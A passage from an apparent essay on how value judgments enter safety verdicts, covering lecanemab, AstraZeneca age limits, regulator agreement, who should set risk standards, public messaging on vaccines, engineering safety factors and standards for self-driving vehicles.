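If these figures are even roughly right, lecanemab's benefit grows past the thresholds it missed at 18 months. Someone who thought a half-point benefit too small could then change her verdict without lowering her standard.

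But the comparison is much weaker than the original trial. The 351 are only about 39% of the 898 people who started on lecanemab. People who deteriorated quickly or had serious side effects were probably more likely to stop, which would make those who remained look unusually healthy. The result also depends on the choice of outside study, since the two comparisons differ by 0.49 points at five years, more than the benefit measured in the placebo-controlled trial. Nonino and his co-authors had already objected, in their reply to Van Weehaeghe and colleagues, that this kind of evidence lacks a proper control group. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) noted that the companies had presented the results at a conference but not yet published them in a journal.

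An earlier comparison from the same extension is more informative. People had been randomly assigned to start lecanemab at once or after 18 months on placebo. Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva report that over three years the early starters took longer to get worse and the late starters did not catch up. This supports a lasting benefit, though patients and doctors knew by then that everyone was on the drug. It doesn't show that the benefit keeps growing.

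The five-year results are more useful on harm. *Five-year data of continuous Leqembi treatment show increasing benefit over time* (2026), from BioArctic, Eisai's Swedish partner on the drug, reports that 13.5% of patients had swelling in the first year, 3.6% in the second and about 1% or less in each later year. Patients who could not tolerate the drug had presumably left by the later years, so the fall partly reflects who remained. Still, it suggests that a patient faces most of the risk early and may get most of the benefit later. Two well-informed patients could differ on how to weigh a danger this year against a slower decline in four years' time.

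### Age limits for the AstraZeneca vaccine

European countries disagreed more visibly in 2021 over AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. In March, doctors in Denmark and Norway reported rare blood clots in vaccinated people, along with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The EMA said on 11 March that nothing indicated the vaccine had caused these conditions, but by 7 April its safety committee wanted them listed as a very rare side effect (Engebretsen and Baker, 2022, *The Rational World Paradigm, the Narrative Paradigm and the Politics of Pharmaceutical*).

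The EMA continued to hold that the benefits of AstraZeneca's vaccine outweighed its risks for adults, but national authorities set different age limits that spring. Britain advised people under 30 to take another vaccine if they could. France reserved it for people 55 and over, Germany and Italy recommended it for those 60 and over, and Sweden and Finland set the limit at 65. Denmark and Norway stopped using it.

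Britain's limit is the easiest to reconstruct because the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge published estimates by age. For every 100,000 people vaccinated, the first two columns of figures show the intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks, and the third shows the serious clots it would cause. The last column is the first divided by the third.

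| Age | Admissions prevented, low infection rate | Admissions prevented, high infection rate | Clots caused | Admissions prevented per clot, low infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 95.6 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 127.7 | 0.2 | 70 |

Suppose a clot is as bad as an admission to intensive care. When infections are rare, the vaccine does slightly more harm than good to people in their twenties and more good than harm to everyone older. When infections are common, it does much more good than harm at every age. Two countries with the same values could therefore set different age limits if one had more infections.

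The sensible age limit also depends on the supply of other vaccines. If a person can get a different vaccine in four weeks, she loses about four weeks of protection by refusing AstraZeneca instead of sixteen, or roughly a quarter of the benefit. For people in their thirties at the low infection rate, that quarter is about 0.7 admissions prevented, slightly less than the 0.8 clots caused. The limit then rises from about 30 to about 40, a change Britain made in May 2021, when infections were low and other vaccines were more plentiful.

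Denmark gave similar reasons for going further. Its health authority said that it basically agreed with the EMA, but that Denmark had the epidemic under control, had already vaccinated many of the people at highest risk and had other vaccines available. The authority's director said he would not have hesitated to use the vaccine during a severe outbreak. On that account, the two bodies disagreed only about what Denmark needed.

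Norway also had different evidence. Doctors there had found the syndrome in five of roughly 130,000 vaccinated people, three of whom died. That is nearly four cases per 100,000, several times the British estimates, though with only five cases the true rate could have been from about one to nine per 100,000. The Norwegian Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine was more likely than COVID-19 to kill people, especially young people, because so few Norwegians were dying of the disease. It added that many Norwegians might refuse the vaccine anyway.

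Engebretsen and Baker see this last remark as a sign that the agency cared about what the public would find convincing, and think such decisions often depend more on identification with the victims than on calculation. But the first part of Norway's argument was a calculation and the second was a forecast of how many people would accept the vaccine, and neither requires unusual values.

Their Canadian example is better evidence of a value judgment. Caroline Quach-Thanh, who chaired Canada's advisory committee on immunisation, said that if her sister took the vaccine while at little risk from the virus and died of a clot, "I'm not sure I could live with it." This suggests she gave more weight to a death the vaccine caused than to one it failed to prevent, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser accuse the FDA of doing. If a clot counts as four times as bad as an admission to intensive care, the vaccine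 does net harm to people in their thirties at the low infection rate, even when no other vaccine is available.

Sweden's minimum age of 65 is harder to explain by circumstances. Sweden had one of the highest infection rates in Europe that spring, which should have favoured a lower minimum than Britain's. But it was still vaccinating mostly older people, so the limit had little effect at first, and Britain relied more heavily on AstraZeneca's vaccine. Swedish officials may also have cared more about avoiding harm from a vaccine they had recommended. The age limits alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so they are poor evidence of national differences in values.

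An earlier disagreement, about how much evidence of benefit was enough, fits the argument from inductive risk more closely. In January 2021 the EMA recommended the vaccine for all adults, although the trials had included few older people. Germany's advisory committee thought there was too little evidence that it worked in people aged 65 and over, and recommended it only for younger adults. Two months later, after further studies of older people, the committee recommended it mainly for people over 60 because of newly reported blood clots.

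### How often regulators agree

Cases like lecanemab attract attention partly because they are unusual. In 2020 Mwango Kashoki and colleagues from the FDA and the EMA compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on whether to approve the drug in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted decisions that an agency later revised. When the agencies disagreed, the most common reason was that they had drawn different conclusions about efficacy, and the next most common was that the companies had given them different clinical data.

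Officials on two continents rarely disagree, which is a reasonable objection to the view that verdicts depend on values, but they agree partly because they approve most applications. Companies seldom spend the money to apply for approval of a hopeless drug. If each agency approved 90% of applications at random, independently of the other, both would approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time. Actual agreement of 91% or more is better than that, but less impressive than it first sounds.

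Counting approvals can also miss disagreements about who should take a drug. Lecanemab would now count as agreement because both agencies eventually approved it, but only the American approval covers people with two copies of ApoE4. Kashoki and her colleagues also compared the approved uses and found that the agencies sometimes differed on them for the same kinds of reasons.

The agencies may agree in the remaining cases because values play no part in their verdicts, or because they share the relevant values. Their staff have similar medical training, follow many of the same international guidelines and regularly consult one another. They all think a death is worse than a rash, so they will agree about a drug that prevents many deaths and causes a few rashes. Laws against murder also involve a value judgment, even though nearly every country has them.

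The decision rule also predicts agreement on most drugs, even if the agencies' values differ somewhat. Moderate differences in values change a verdict only when the benefit is doubtful or barely larger than the harm, as with lecanemab.

If agencies disagree more often about close cases than clear ones, the cause could be different value judgments or small errors in estimating benefits and harms, because both matter most when benefits and harms are nearly equal. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the agencies' estimates as well as their verdicts. If two agencies gave the same figures for a drug's benefits and harms, faced the same alternatives and still disagreed about approving it, measurement error could not explain the disagreement.

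## Whose values should set the standard, and what experts should tell the public

If a verdict contains a value judgment, someone has to make it, for example by deciding whether two extra falls a year per thousand users are few enough for a sleeping pill. In medicine, such judgments have come from the scientists who assess a treatment, from legislatures or ministers, from surveys of people who might take it, and from individual patients.

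### Experts who disclose their values

The best argument for letting experts use their own values is that they can't avoid using some. The pathologists Douglas discussed couldn't ask Congress how to classify each borderline slide. Experts may also know things that bear on the values, as Alexandrova argued, such as how bad a broken hip is for an 85-year-old. If experts say what they assumed, people with other values can take that into account.

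The FDA's 2023 guidance on benefit-risk assessment describes a table in which the agency's reviewers record their judgments. The headings below are the agency's, and the entries are examples of what a reviewer might write for the sleeping pill.

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Many adults sleep badly for months at a time | Insomnia is distressing but rarely dangerous |
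| Current treatment options | Older pills bring sleep sooner but cause dependence | Patients need a pill they can stop taking |
| Benefit | Sleep came nine minutes sooner; nobody has studied use beyond a year | The benefit is small but worth having |
| Risk and risk management | Two extra falls a year per thousand users | The risk is acceptable if the label warns frail patients |

The reviewers then explain how they weighed these points. Someone who rejects the verdict can often find the line where she disagrees with them. But the right-hand column mixes values with findings, since "the benefit is small but worth having" is partly a summary of the trial. The reviewers also give their reasons mostly in words, so a reader learns that they accepted two falls but not whether they would have accepted four.

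The main difficulty with relying on experts is that their values may differ from other people's. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public about chemical risks in *Intuitive Toxicology*. Toxicologists in industry tended to consider chemicals less dangerous than academic and government toxicologists did. The toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people.

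The correlation between employer and opinion has several possible explanations. Companies may influence the people they pay. People who already think most chemicals are harmless may be more willing to work for a chemical company. Industry toxicologists may also know more about how factories control exposure, in which case some of the difference comes from knowledge rather than values. The survey also doesn't show which group was right. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following toxicologists who change jobs, or by giving people from each group the same unpublished data. The survey is still a good reason not to let a panel drawn from one kind of employer set a standard for everyone.

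Disclosure is of limited help. A patient who learns that a reviewer used to work for a drug company doesn't know whether to add one fall or ten to the estimate, or whether to change it at all.

### Legislators and ministers

Elected politicians have a stronger claim than scientists to impose a standard on people who disagree with it, because voters can remove them. Many scientists thought the Delaney clause foolish, but it was clear that Congress had made that judgment and could change it. But legislators often pass the question back to experts by writing a word like "safe" into the law. Ministers can decide particular cases, but it has to be clear which judgments are theirs.

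British advice on vaccinating children against COVID-19 shows one way to divide the work. In August and September 2021, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the government, considered vaccinating healthy children aged 12 to 15. It estimated that giving one dose to a million of them would prevent about 87 hospital admissions, including two to intensive care, and cause between 3 and 17 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Most of these cases seemed mild, but nobody yet knew their long-term effects.

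White (2025), in *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice*, uses the official documents to trace what happened next. The committee agreed that the health benefits were marginally greater than the known harms, but it wanted benefits for children to outweigh risks "markedly". It voted not to recommend the vaccine on health grounds alone, and said it was not advising against a vaccination programme. It had no evidence about missed schooling, which it considered outside its remit, and it suggested that ministers consult the chief medical officers of the four UK nations. The officers accepted the committee's advice, counted less disruption to education as a further benefit, and recommended one dose.

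An American committee had already recommended two doses for the same age group in May. The three bodies counted different benefits.

| Body | Benefits it counted | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| JCVI | Direct health benefits to healthy children aged 12 to 15 | Not on health grounds alone |
| UK chief medical officers | Health, education and other benefits to the same children | One dose |
| US advisory committee | Health benefits to the children, and less transmission to everyone | Two doses |

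White concludes that the bodies disagreed mainly about the standard rather than the science. This is convincing for the two British bodies, since the chief medical officers started from the JCVI's own assessment. It is less convincing for the Americans, who decided four months earlier from a single trial, before reports of myocarditis began to come in. But White notes that they kept their recommendation after the reports arrived.

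The British arrangement let the public see which consideration had decided the matter, but it didn't settle whether that consideration was legitimate. White reports an objection from the philosopher Alberto Giubilini, who pointed out that the government had itself caused much of the disruption by closing schools and sending infected children home. If a government may count relief from its own restrictions as a benefit, it could justify a great many treatments. The British government might have done better to relax the restrictions, unless they protected other people. In that case, the children were being vaccinated partly for those people's sake.

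The JCVI had not always kept to its own standard, either. It had earlier recommended flu vaccine for children from the age of two, mostly to protect older people and others at high risk. In the summer of 2021 it recommended COVID-19 vaccine for children who lived with someone with a weak immune system, and said the main benefit was to that person. These decisions may all have been right, but a parent couldn't have learned from the remit whether the committee would ever recommend vaccinating her child for the sake of others.

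The main difficulty with political authority is that a majority can keep deciding against the same people. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, proposes that officials who set a group's interests aside should say so and compensate that group later. For example, a government that closed schools to protect older people could later pay for extra teaching. This is fair when the loss can be repaired, but as Popa recognises, compensation can't restore the health of a child who has suffered a side effect.

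### Surveys of the people affected

A government could instead find out what the people affected want. The argument for this is that officials often guess wrong, and that patients know best what it is like to live with a disease. In the early 2010s the FDA sponsored such a survey on weight-loss devices, covering 540 American adults with a body mass index of 30 or more.

The survey used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products. For example, they might choose between a device that brings a 10% weight loss with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and one that brings a 5% loss with no such risk. If respondents split evenly, the extra 5% is just worth the extra risk to the average respondent. From many such choices, researchers can calculate the greatest risk people would accept for a given benefit, and the smallest benefit they would require for a given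 risk.

Patients' answers varied a great deal. A relatively risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from a device that reduced her body weight by about 10% for five years, while more cautious patients wanted a larger benefit.

The FDA used the results when it considered the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. According to the FDA's *Maestro Rechargeable System*, the main trial randomly assigned 162 people to the working implant and 77 to a sham one. The goal was for people with the working implant to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the sham group, a margin chosen as clinically meaningful. After a year, they had lost 24.4% of it, against 15.9% in the sham group. The 8.5-point difference was statistically significant but missed the target. A second target was for at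 least 55% of patients to lose a fifth of their excess weight, but only 52.5% did. Serious problems from the device or its implantation affected 3.7% of patients, well below the safety limit of 15%.

The FDA's outside advisers voted narrowly in 2014 that the company had not shown the device to be effective, but most of them voted that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved it in January 2015, and The Hospitalist reported that the agency cited the panel's advice, the trial and the survey. RTI International, whose researchers ran the survey with the FDA, described this as the first time a study of patients' preferences had affected the approval of a new device.

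A critic could say that the FDA changed its standard after the device failed to meet it. A defender could answer that experts had set the 10-point margin, and that the survey showed some patients would settle for less. That answer is reasonable about values, but the weight-loss figures need careful reading. People with the working implant lost about 11 kilograms on average, or nearly 10% of their body weight, which sounds close to what a risk-tolerant patient wanted. But people with the sham implant, who received the same counselling on diet and exercise, lost about 7 kilograms, so the device itself accounted for about 4 kilograms, or 3% of body weight. An earlier trial with 294 patients had found practically no difference between the real device and a sham. The company blamed patients who hadn't kept the device charged, an explanation that a survey of patients' preferences can't confirm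 or rule out.

Ho, Saha and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks*, describe preference studies as adding to evidence of safety and effectiveness, not replacing it. They think such studies are most useful when the decision is close, when patients disagree with doctors, or when the benefit and the harm come at different times.

Surveys also leave value judgments to the people who run them. When the FDA asked whether risk-tolerant patients would want a device, it had already decided that a willing minority was enough. If it had used the average respondent, it might have demanded more weight loss. Ho and colleagues note that including a preference study in an application is optional, so a company can leave one out if patients turn out to be cautious. *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy* (2019) adds that the FDA's 2016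 guidance didn't explain exactly how to collect data that the agency would accept. Researchers have continued to run such surveys. For example, *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss* (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025) used discrete choices to inform FDA decisions about ways of attaching artificial legs.

The JCVI used public opinion for a different purpose. Its rule that benefits for children must markedly outweigh risks came partly from research showing that the British public puts more weight on safety than on benefits for childhood vaccines. As White points out, the committee wanted to know what parents would accept so that enough would take part. What parents will accept may differ from what they think is right, since a parent might refuse a vaccine for her own child and still believe that the country should offer it.

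### Patients who choose for themselves

Since patients vary so much, a regulator could let each of them decide. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC, 2015), a partnership that includes device companies and the FDA, imagined a device whose chances of helping and of harming are the same for every patient. Patients differ only in how much they care about each outcome, and for 12% of them the benefits outweigh the risks. If everyone used the device, it would do more harm than good by the patients' own standards. But if a million people have the disease, a ban would deprive 120,000 of something they have good reason to want. MDIC suggested that a regulator might approve the device for that minority alone.

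The minority is hard to identify. A blood test can identify people with two copies of ApoE4, but not people who would rather risk an infection than spend another week in hospital. Preference studies generally can't predict what an individual patient wants, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, so somebody has to explain the numbers to her and ask what she prefers.

The FDA did roughly this with alosetron (sold as Lotronex), a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. It approved the drug in February 2000 for women whose main symptom was diarrhoea. By November it had reviewed 70 reports of serious harm. Forty-nine were cases of ischaemic colitis, in which the blood supply to the bowel fails, and 21 were cases of severe constipation. Three of the 70 patients had died. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that month.

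Many patients were angry. Some had been unable to work or leave the house before they took alosetron, and they petitioned the FDA to bring it back. In June 2002 the agency allowed it back for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not helped. Doctors had to enrol in a programme, and patients had to sign a statement that they understood the risks. The recommended starting dose was also lower.

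In the trials, for every 1,000 women who took alosetron instead of a placebo, between 100 and 200 more had adequate relief. About 3 in 1,000 developed ischaemic colitis within six months. A woman with mild cramps might refuse that trade-off, while one who can't hold a job because of her symptoms might accept it. Withdrawing the drug in effect imposed the first woman's judgment on the second. The new programme let the second woman decide, though the FDA still determined who was ill enough to have the choice.

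Individual choice is the best of the four answers when the same person receives the benefit and bears the risk, but it depends on the other three. The patient relies on experts for the figure of 3 in 1,000, and if companies could sell any drug that somebody was willing to try, they would have little reason to pay for trials that produce such figures. Her signature also doesn't prove that she understood the figures. Choice works less well when other people bear the risk. A driver's sleeping pill can endanger other people on the road, and a twelve-year-old can't take full responsibility for a vaccine that mainly protects her grandparents. In those cases somebody with public authority has to set the standard, and they can use surveys to find out what the people affected think.

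### "Safe and effective" as a public message

Most people hear only the verdict, whoever sets the standard. In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, and officials told the public that it was safe and effective. In the main trial of more than 40,000 people, 8 who received the vaccine and 162 who received a placebo fell ill with COVID-19. This was excellent evidence that the vaccine prevented illness in the first months. The trial wasn't designed to measure how well the vaccine stopped people from infecting others, and it couldn't yet show how long protection would last. Many people took "effective" to cover both, and some felt deceived when vaccinated friends caught the virus.

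A fuller message can be short. For the sleeping pill, a regulator could say: "People who take it fall asleep nine minutes sooner on average, and it causes two extra falls a year per thousand users. We think that is worth it for most adults, but frail people may want to decide differently." This separates the measurements from the judgment and makes clear that the judgment is the regulator's.

The philosopher Stephen John gave the most serious argument against such openness in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018). He argued that most people can't check scientists' claims, so they rely on a rough idea of how good science works. If they believe that good scientists never disagree or let values influence them, they will think less of scientists who admit to either, and may reject advice that deserves their trust.

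Three papers on children's COVID-19 vaccines, from the journal *Diametros*, take the other side. In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) mainly argue that expressing confidence can preserve trust for a while but destroy it later, because experts who declare a new vaccine safe while data on rare side effects are still coming in will look unreliable if a problem appears. They want experts to admit their uncertainty and to acknowledge that some of their disagreements are about values.

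Some countries introduced a dengue vaccine despite one group's warnings. In the Philippines, more than 800,000 children had received it before the manufacturer announced in 2017 that it could make later dengue infections worse in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. Surveys found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018. The case shows how much trust officials can lose when an assurance of safety proves wrong. Trust might have fallen even if they had been franker, since the risk was real and politicians exploited it.

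White adds that people can accept advice more readily if they can see that its values match their interests, which requires the values to be visible. Popa answers John more directly, observing that the belief that science is perfectly certain also helps opponents of vaccines, who encourage people to "do their own research" and then treat every remaining doubt as a scandal. She would rather change people's expectations, so that they trust scientists for dealing fairly with disagreement and not for having none. This is a good long-term aim, but John could reply that a health ministry can't re-educate the public before the next winter's vaccination campaign.

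### Experiments on openness

Whether openness lowers trust is partly a question of fact, and a few researchers have tested it. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) ran two online experiments in the United States, each with about 500 people. Participants read about an imaginary scientist who had studied bisphenol A. Depending on the version, he said he prioritized public health, said he prioritized economic growth, or didn't mention his values. He concluded that the chemical was either harmful or not, and in the second experiment he also recommended a policy.

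Acknowledging values sometimes made the scientist less credible. People found him more credible if they shared his values, and also if his conclusion went against those values, as when a scientist who favours economic growth reports that an industrial chemical is dangerous. The second result makes sense, because a conclusion the scientist didn't want is less likely to be wishful thinking.

Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment with almost 1,000 Americans and found no clear evidence that disclosing values generally reduced trust in the scientist. Participants trusted him more if he put public health first than if he put economic growth first, largely regardless of their own priorities. They also trusted him more when he found that the chemical was harmful.

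Popa calls this evidence mixed, which is fair. It counts against the fear that any mention of values will ruin a scientist's reputation. But it hardly tests John's argument about what happens when people learn that science in general depends on value judgments. Reading about one imaginary scientist probably doesn't change anyone's view of science as a whole. The experiments also measured only how much people trusted him, not whether they were right to.

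A disclosure that takes sides in party politics seems riskier. In an experiment with 4,260 Americans, the economist Floyd Zhang (2023) showed some of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who saw this trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. An endorsement is very different from saying how many falls are acceptable, but the experiment shows that a disclosure can make the people who most need persuading trust scientists less.

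The most relevant experiment for "safe and effective" concerned facts rather than values. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Communication About Negative Features of COVID-19 Vaccines*, gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Frank descriptions of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories without making people more willing to take the vaccine. This is fairly strong evidence against bland messages, though the participants were responding to a description, not deciding at a clinic. Officials may therefore have to choose between more vaccinations now and more trust later, which also involves values.

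### A factual dispute disguised as one about values

Some disputes over safety are about evidence, even if safety verdicts can also contain value judgments. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new text called that statement "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change.

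No study can exclude every possible effect, so the complaint that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism resembles Rudner's argument. But the size of the effect that remains possible also matters. A Danish study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine followed 657,461 children, of whom about 1% were diagnosed with autism. The autism rate was 7% lower among vaccinated children, and the data were compatible with anything from 15% lower to 2% higher. Even a 2% increase would mean about two extra cases per 10,000 children.

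The rewritten page was mostly about vaccines that babies receive in their first year, several of which contain aluminium. In 2025 another Danish study, of about 1.2 million children, found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminium from vaccines. Almost all the children had received some, so the study provided little evidence about those who had received none. Still, if aluminium in vaccines were an important cause of autism, larger doses should have led to more autism.

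Someone who cares a great deal about autism could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before accepting a vaccine than someone who cares less. They would have to be equally demanding about refusing it, because some unvaccinated babies catch whooping cough and die. Values set the threshold in the decision rule for approving drugs, but they can't make a link with autism more likely, because *p* depends on the evidence. The claim that authorities had ignored good evidence of a link is also a factual one, and it is wrong. Scientists have found serious faults in the best-known studies that reported a link. Popa cites the most notorious case, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield, who fabricated evidence against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. She argues that a scientific community should hear its dissenters but exclude claims that rest on invented data.

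Some disagreements about vaccine policy are about values, such as whether a state may exclude unvaccinated children from school. A parent can accept all the Danish results and still oppose such a rule, and officials who call her ignorant are mistaking a disagreement about values for one about facts. Kennedy's office gave him some authority over questions of that kind, but none over whether vaccines cause autism. The value judgment in "safe" does not excuse a false claim about harm, even if the person who makes it holds his values sincerely or won an election on them.

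## Judging machines and self-driving vehicles safe

Engineers state their standards more openly than most experts do. A bridge designer looks up the safety margins her building code requires, and anyone with a copy of the code can check her calculations. Engineering is therefore a good test of how much of the value judgment in "safe" disappears once the standard is published.

### Tolerable risk

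ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and a tolerable risk as one that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". An earlier edition, ISO/IEC (1990), defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the current one treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Both editions' definitions of safety are close to Lowrance's.

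Taken literally, the definition makes safety a question of fact, because a pollster could find out which risks a society accepts. But people disagree about how much danger to accept from a chainsaw, and the definition doesn't specify whose view counts. The guide also lists other considerations, including cost-effectiveness and the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Because a poll can't weigh these against one another, the committee that writes a chainsaw standard has to do it.

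ISO/IEC advise drafters to name a property instead of using the word "safe" where they can, as in "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering". A laboratory can measure how well a floor resists slipping, and the buyer can then judge whether that is good enough for a hospital corridor.

### Safety factors, failure rates and reasonable cost

Engineers use safety factors to allow for what they don't know about a structure. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe a common method in simplified form. The designer takes a high estimate of the load, *S*, typically one that the real load has only a 5% chance of exceeding. She also takes a low estimate of the strength, *R*, typically one that 95% of similar beams would exceed. The code gives her a factor *a* for the load and a factor *b* for the strength, and the beam passes if

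*S* × *a* ≤ *R* / *b*.

Suppose a beam's load is 100 kilonewtons, its strength is 180, and the safety factors are 1.5 for load and 1.2 for strength. Multiplying the load by 1.5 and dividing the strength by 1.2 both give 150, so the beam just passes.

Engineers measure the loads and strengths, but somebody chose the 5% cut-offs and the two factors. Part of each factor covers measurement error, which is mostly a technical matter. Another part can depend on how many people will be in or near the structure, so a school may need stronger beams than a barn. The rule's writers judged that a mistake about the school would be worse than one about the barn.

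Toxicologists use similar factors. They commonly divide the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals by 10, because people may be more sensitive than animals, and often by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others. Clausen and Cantwell imagine a chemical that blinds rats, with a harmless dose of 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 10 once gives 0.4 milligrams for people. But because both the rat data and the difference between species are uncertain, the highest harmless dose for people could be anything from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams. The rule would therefore allow a dose of 0.3 milligrams, although the data don't rule out that this dose causes blindness. Clausen and Cantwell add that some safety factors changed gradually over many years and that people have forgotten some of the reasons, so publishing these factors wouldn't fully explain them.

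Aviation regulators require that any single kind of failure that would destroy an airliner happen, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours. European regulators explain in their guidance where the figure came from. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" by their own account, that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The accident rate was measured, but deciding that it was good enough was a value judgment, and the figure of a hundred was a convenient guess.

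British law on safety at work relies less on fixed targets and requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call a risk that meets this test ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed by an underground collapse, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

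Suppose a guard on a machine would prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in all. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. If they take "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, the firm must fit the guard unless it costs over £1.2 million. The 0.01 comes from accident records and the guard's cost from suppliers' prices, but officials choose the £2 million and the multiple of three. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, also normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable. The tenfold difference is a value judgment about how much more risk is acceptable for people who are paid to take it.

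### Which driver to compare with

Officials used to divide the job of keeping cars safe between engineers, who tested the vehicle, and examiners, who tested the driver. A self-driving vehicle is both vehicle and driver, so regulators have to decide how well it must drive.

The average human driver is the easiest standard to measure, because police and insurers keep records of crashes. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose drivers in general have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and careful, competent drivers have 50. A self-driving fleet with 80 would beat the average, but a careful driver who gave up her own car for it would see her injury crash rate rise by 60%.

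A regulator could require the fleet to reach 50 first. This would protect the careful driver, but average drivers would have 2,000 more injury crashes for every 10 billion miles they drove while waiting than if they had used the fleet. Even if they agreed on all the figures, someone who wants to minimise injuries may prefer the lower standard, while someone who thinks no company should expose a careful person to extra danger may prefer the higher one.

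British courts already judge human driving against the standard of a careful and competent driver. Turning that standard into a measurement is harder, because calling a driver "careful" both describes and praises them. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete comparison, with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

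A third standard is freedom from unreasonable risk. It doesn't require a comparison with human drivers, so it can cover dangers they don't pose, such as a software fault that affects thousands of cars at once. But it also involves the most explicit value judgment of the three. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard on electronic faults, defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

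Regulators can combine these standards. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to show that their systems are both free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

### How far Britain has got

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle drives itself "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". The transport secretary must prepare a statement of principles for applying those words. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

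A draft appeared in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It sets the standard at the lowest level the Act permits, which is equivalence to careful and competent drivers. The department argued that a higher standard would delay vehicles that might save lives, and that nobody had defined what such a standard would involve. The draft's ten principles about behaviour include obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards proactively and behaving predictably.

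Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years, British crash records are unreliable in places, and a minister has to decide before the crashes have happened. These are good reasons to postpone a numerical target, but they don't count against adopting one once the vehicles have driven enough miles.

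Britain has not yet authorised a vehicle under this standard. The consultation closed in September 2026, and in October the industry group techUK said the department would analyse the responses (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to reach Parliament in 2027. The government hopes to have the whole system working in the second half of that year, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

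Companies can apply to run driverless taxis under a pilot scheme. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) records that ministers put the rules for passenger permits before Parliament in April. But when Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxis in September, they used ordinary minicab licences, so the law still required a human driver. The journalist Darius Popa reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that the pilot scheme remained unused.

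### How many miles would prove it

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If its true rate were *r* deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, we need that chance to be no more than 5%:

e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *rn* ≥ 3.0, so the fleet needs about 3/*r* miles.

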